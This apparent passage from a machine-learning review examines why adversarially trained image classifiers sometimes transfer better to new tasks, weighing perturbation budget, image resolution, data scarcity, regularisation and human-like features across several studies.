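This is the most informative result in the study, because changing the resolution alone reversed the ranking. It also explains why a comparison at a fixed budget can seem to contradict the main result. Terzi and colleagues used a budget of 3 throughout. They found losses on near tasks, such as classifying dogs and birds, and all four of their gains were on low-resolution targets.

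Fine-tuning also removed most of the difference on shrunk images. The robust ResNet-50 scored between 0.6 points lower and 3.7 points higher than the ordinary one, so an ordinary network can largely adapt to blurred images if all its weights can change.

### Why a large budget removes fine detail

Salman and colleagues illustrate the role of the perturbation budget ε with an artificial task. Every image is black except for one pixel, which has brightness s in one class and 0 in the other. A linear classifier can separate the two images however small s is. But if s is less than ε, an attacker can turn one image into the other. A network whose output never changes under perturbations of size ε must therefore give both images the same output. If its features don't change either, no classifier trained on them can tell the classes apart.

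Real networks become less sensitive, not completely insensitive. Suppose the distance between the two images' features is K times the distance between the images, and unrelated variation in the features has a standard deviation of 0.1. A classifier with its boundary halfway between the classes then gives these results:

| Sensitivity K | Difference s between the images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 99.4% |
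| 0.2 | 0.5 | 69.1% |
| 0.2 | 5 | over 99.99% |

Lower sensitivity ruins the fine distinction but leaves the coarse one intact. If the unrelated variation also fell to a fifth of its size, neither distinction would be lost. Adversarial training presumably reduces some of that variation too, which is one way a moderate perturbation budget could help.

Enlarging an image makes its details coarser, in that changing them takes a larger l2 perturbation. When a CIFAR image is enlarged eightfold in each direction, one pixel becomes a block of about 64, so a change to that pixel becomes about √64 = 8 times as large in the l2 norm. A perturbation budget of 3 on the enlarged image therefore corresponds to about 0.4 on the original. Class differences that a person can see in a tiny image are usually much larger than that.

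The best budgets fit this account. Salman and colleagues report values of 3 for CIFAR-10, 1 for CIFAR-100, and about ten times less for most other targets. A ResNet-50 trained with a budget of 0.1 reaches 74.8% accuracy on ImageNet, a percentage point below ordinary training. A perturbation that uses the full 4/255 allowed on the RobustBench leaderboard has an l2 length of about 6, so a budget of 0.1 offers little protection by that standard. On most full-resolution targets, then, the networks that transfer best are only slightly less accurate and slightly more robust than ordinary ones. Much lower source accuracy coincides with much better transfer mainly on low-resolution images.

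### When target data are scarce

Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, varied the number of target images. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 (76.1% ImageNet accuracy) with one adversarially trained using an l2 budget of 3 (57.9%). They retrained the last three blocks of each network, which contain nine convolutional layers, and trained a new classifier. Each cell shows ordinary accuracy followed by robust accuracy. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters.

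| Target | 100 images | 1,600 images | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.5% / 51.9% | 79.7% / 83.8% | 95.4% / 95.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.0% / 8.5% | 37.9% / 45.6% | 78.5% / 79.2% |
| SVHN | 23.5% / 37.9% | 62.1% / 77.8% | 95.3% / 96.0% |
| KMNIST | 34.3% / 51.8% | 74.1% / 85.0% | 98.1% / 98.4% |

The robust network's lead reached 25 points on SVHN with 400 training images, but fell below one point on every target with the full training set. On four of the six targets, a network trained from scratch on the full target set did better than the robust one.

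When the target set is small, training can do little to correct features that respond badly to the new images. The robust network therefore has the largest advantage when its starting features already suit the target. However, all six target sets contain low-resolution images, so the study does not show that robust networks need fewer examples for detailed photographs.

Even on these targets, an adversarially trained network can transfer worse than an ordinary one if its training budget is too large. With full training sets, the network trained with an l-infinity budget of 8/255 scored 76.1% on CIFAR-100 and 94.6% on CIFAR-10, below the ordinary network on both.

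Shafahi and colleagues found that a robust ImageNet network trained under an l-infinity limit transferred worse to both CIFAR datasets than an ordinary one. Utrera and colleagues respond that their own l2 network transfers better. The choice of norm cannot fully explain the difference, because Salman and colleagues' l-infinity networks beat ordinary ones on both datasets at all five budgets they tried. With fixed features and a budget of 4/255, their ResNet-50 scored 77.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 55.6% for the ordinary version.

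### Regularisation as a rival explanation

Adversarial training may improve transfer because it is a form of regularisation, which restricts the features a network can learn, rather than because it makes the network robust. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) give this explanation in *Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better*. If they are right, other forms of regularisation should improve transfer too.

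Their theorem concerns a relative measure, the target loss minus the source loss. Let F be the set of feature extractors that a training method can produce. Then

target loss − source loss ≤ max over f in F of | best source loss with f − best target loss with f |

"Best" means the lowest loss that any allowed classifier can reach on the features f. The trained network is one member of F, so the gap between its two losses cannot exceed the largest gap in F. Stronger regularisation removes members from F, which cannot increase the largest gap.

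The bound shows why regularisation can make source and target performance more alike, but both could be poor. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that good target performance also requires a low source loss, which strong regularisation can raise. Their experiments mostly report a relative score, the change in target accuracy minus the change in source accuracy. This score can be misleading because it is positive whenever source accuracy falls more than target accuracy. On Pets, Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50 with a budget of 3 lost 8.4 points of target accuracy and 13.0 points of ImageNet accuracy, which would give it a relative score of +4.6.

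Xu and colleagues also argue that robustness is neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer. They suppose that all real images, in both tasks, lie on a thin surface within the space of possible images. A perturbation can push an image off this surface, where the network's behavior affects its robustness but not its accuracy in either task. The argument shows that a network can in principle have either property without the other, but not how often this happens in trained networks.

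To test the theory, they changed the regularisation of a ResNet-18 and measured fixed-feature transfer from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 and from CIFAR-10 to SVHN:

- Making the final layer's weights larger, which lets the features be smaller, improved relative transfer and reduced robust accuracy. The correlation between the two was about −0.9.
- Penalising the features' sensitivity to the input, or the size of the earlier layers' weights, also improved relative transfer. Strong penalties lowered robust accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to poorer performance on the source task.
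- Adding random noise to the training images improved relative transfer. A little noise raised robust accuracy and a lot lowered it.
- Rotating or shifting the images had no clear effect on transfer.

Absolute target accuracy usually rose as well. Most of these methods could beat ordinary training, and some beat adversarial training, though a strong penalty on sensitivity lowered target accuracy.

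Looser classes are another possible explanation for the final-layer result. When Kornblith and colleagues compared losses, they found that a stronger penalty on the final layer's weights tightened the classes and lowered accuracy on Cars by ten points. Xu and colleagues' larger final-layer weights are the reverse of that change, so they may have improved transfer by loosening the classes. If so, tightening the classes would harm transfer and slightly improve robustness, as one of the explanations in the proposed experiment predicts. Xu and colleagues did not measure class tightness, and they tested robustness only at small budgets, 0.25 with projected gradient descent and 0.2 with parts of AutoAttack.

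To test transfer from ImageNet to CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues also trained networks on images they had blurred, or shrunk and enlarged again. Relative transfer improved while robust accuracy fell. This supports the resolution explanation more than the theorem. In their analysis, a random change to the images counts as regularisation only if it leaves an image unchanged on average. They say rotation had no effect because it fails this condition, but blurring fails it too. Blurring probably helps because it prepares the network for blurry target images.

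Comparing robust training with training on random noise is a cleaner test of whether worst-case perturbations add anything. Utrera and colleagues trained a source network with random perturbations limited to the same l2 length, 3, as the worst-case ones. It transferred better than the ordinary network but clearly less well than networks trained on worst-case perturbations. Simple regularisation can therefore supply part of the gain, but the rest seems to need perturbations aimed at the network's most sensitive directions. A single attack step per image gave most of the benefit of 20 steps.

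Greater within-class variation is doubtful as a main cause of better transfer, because adversarially trained networks can lose almost as much of this variation on their training images as ordinary networks do.

### Whether robust features are more like human ones

A more ambitious explanation is that robust training makes a network rely on the patterns people use, and that these patterns are useful for many tasks. Engstrom and colleagues proposed the first part, and both transfer studies from 2020 describe their results as consistent with it.

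Utrera and colleagues looked for evidence with influence functions, which estimate how much a training image affects the prediction on a given test image. The influence is −g₁ᵀH⁻¹g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the loss on the two images and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. After fine-tuning on 3,200 CIFAR-10 images, the most influential training image had the same label as the test image 78.6% of the time for the robust network and 55.1% for the ordinary one. In their examples, the robust network's most influential image also often looked like the test image. For a test image of a blue car, it was another blue car, while the ordinary network's was a red truck.

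However, this measurement provides little evidence about whether the robust network uses the patterns people use. Influence of this kind is closely related to proximity in a space defined by the network's gradients, so the result mainly shows that the robust network groups CIFAR-10 images by class more consistently. Any network that transfers well to CIFAR-10 should tend to do that, whatever patterns it uses.

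Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared robust networks with people. They took four of the strongest robust ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to search for pictures to which two of them confidently gave different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels for each of 1,008 pictures, and each picture received ten judgments.

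On the pictures designed around it, each of the four networks agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The two networks compared on each picture always chose opposite labels, so every human answer matched exactly one of them and the networks' average had to be 50%. The main finding is that none of the four stood out, whereas in the researchers' simulations a network with human-like category boundaries would have agreed with people about 86% of the time.

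Robust networks that were not used to make the pictures give a fairer estimate of the gap between networks and people. Seventeen such networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Among these seventeen, networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people detectably more often.

These results rule out the claim that robust training gives a network human categories. It may still bring a network's categories closer to human ones than ordinary training does, but the main comparison can't test this because it includes no ordinary networks. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which people usually agreed with the robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one. The study also tests final decisions, whereas transfer depends on the features those decisions are based on.

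The transfer results count against human-likeness as the main cause of better transfer. People can tell textures apart, yet the adversarially trained ResNet-50 with a budget of 3 scored 59.6% on Textures, compared with 68.1% for the ordinary one. Preferring shapes to textures, as people do, is also not enough to make a network transfer as well as an adversarially trained one. Salman and colleagues found that networks trained on Stylized ImageNet, whose images keep their outlines but have altered textures, transferred less well than adversarially trained networks on every target compared.

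### Robust training of large pre-trained encoders

Many applications now start from a large encoder, such as CLIP, trained on a huge collection of images without class labels. Adversarial pre-training takes much more compute than ordinary pre-training, so a common alternative is to fine-tune an already trained encoder on perturbed images.

This alternative usually lowers accuracy on unmodified images. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) cites an earlier method that raised accuracy under attack from 35.58% to 62.28% but lowered standard accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%. The paper's own method combines two adversarially fine-tuned encoders with a third network trained only on unmodified images, and weights their answers by confidence. It often improves standard accuracy substantially, but much of that improvement may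 come from the third network, so the result does not show that the robust encoders have better features. Fine-tuning a finished encoder also differs from Salman and colleagues' procedure, which trains the network on perturbed images from the start.

Kumano studies adversarial pre-training theoretically, using a simplified transformer that learns a new task from labelled examples in its input, without changing its weights. After adversarial pre-training on many tasks with normally distributed data, a deep enough model approaches the best possible robust accuracy on new tasks, even though the examples it is given for those tasks are unperturbed. Its excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of examples. Ordinary pre-training does not approach the best possible robust accuracy even with unlimited data.

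In this theory, the benefit that transfers is robustness. It can lower standard accuracy, as described earlier, and the model needs more examples to come equally close to its best possible performance. Salman and colleagues found a different benefit, higher accuracy on unmodified images.

Neither 2026 paper settles whether that benefit extends to large encoders. A direct test would pre-train the same encoder with and without adversarial perturbations and compare standard accuracy on new tasks. It would need several perturbation budgets and full-resolution target images, since testing only a large budget on small images would favour the adversarially trained encoder.
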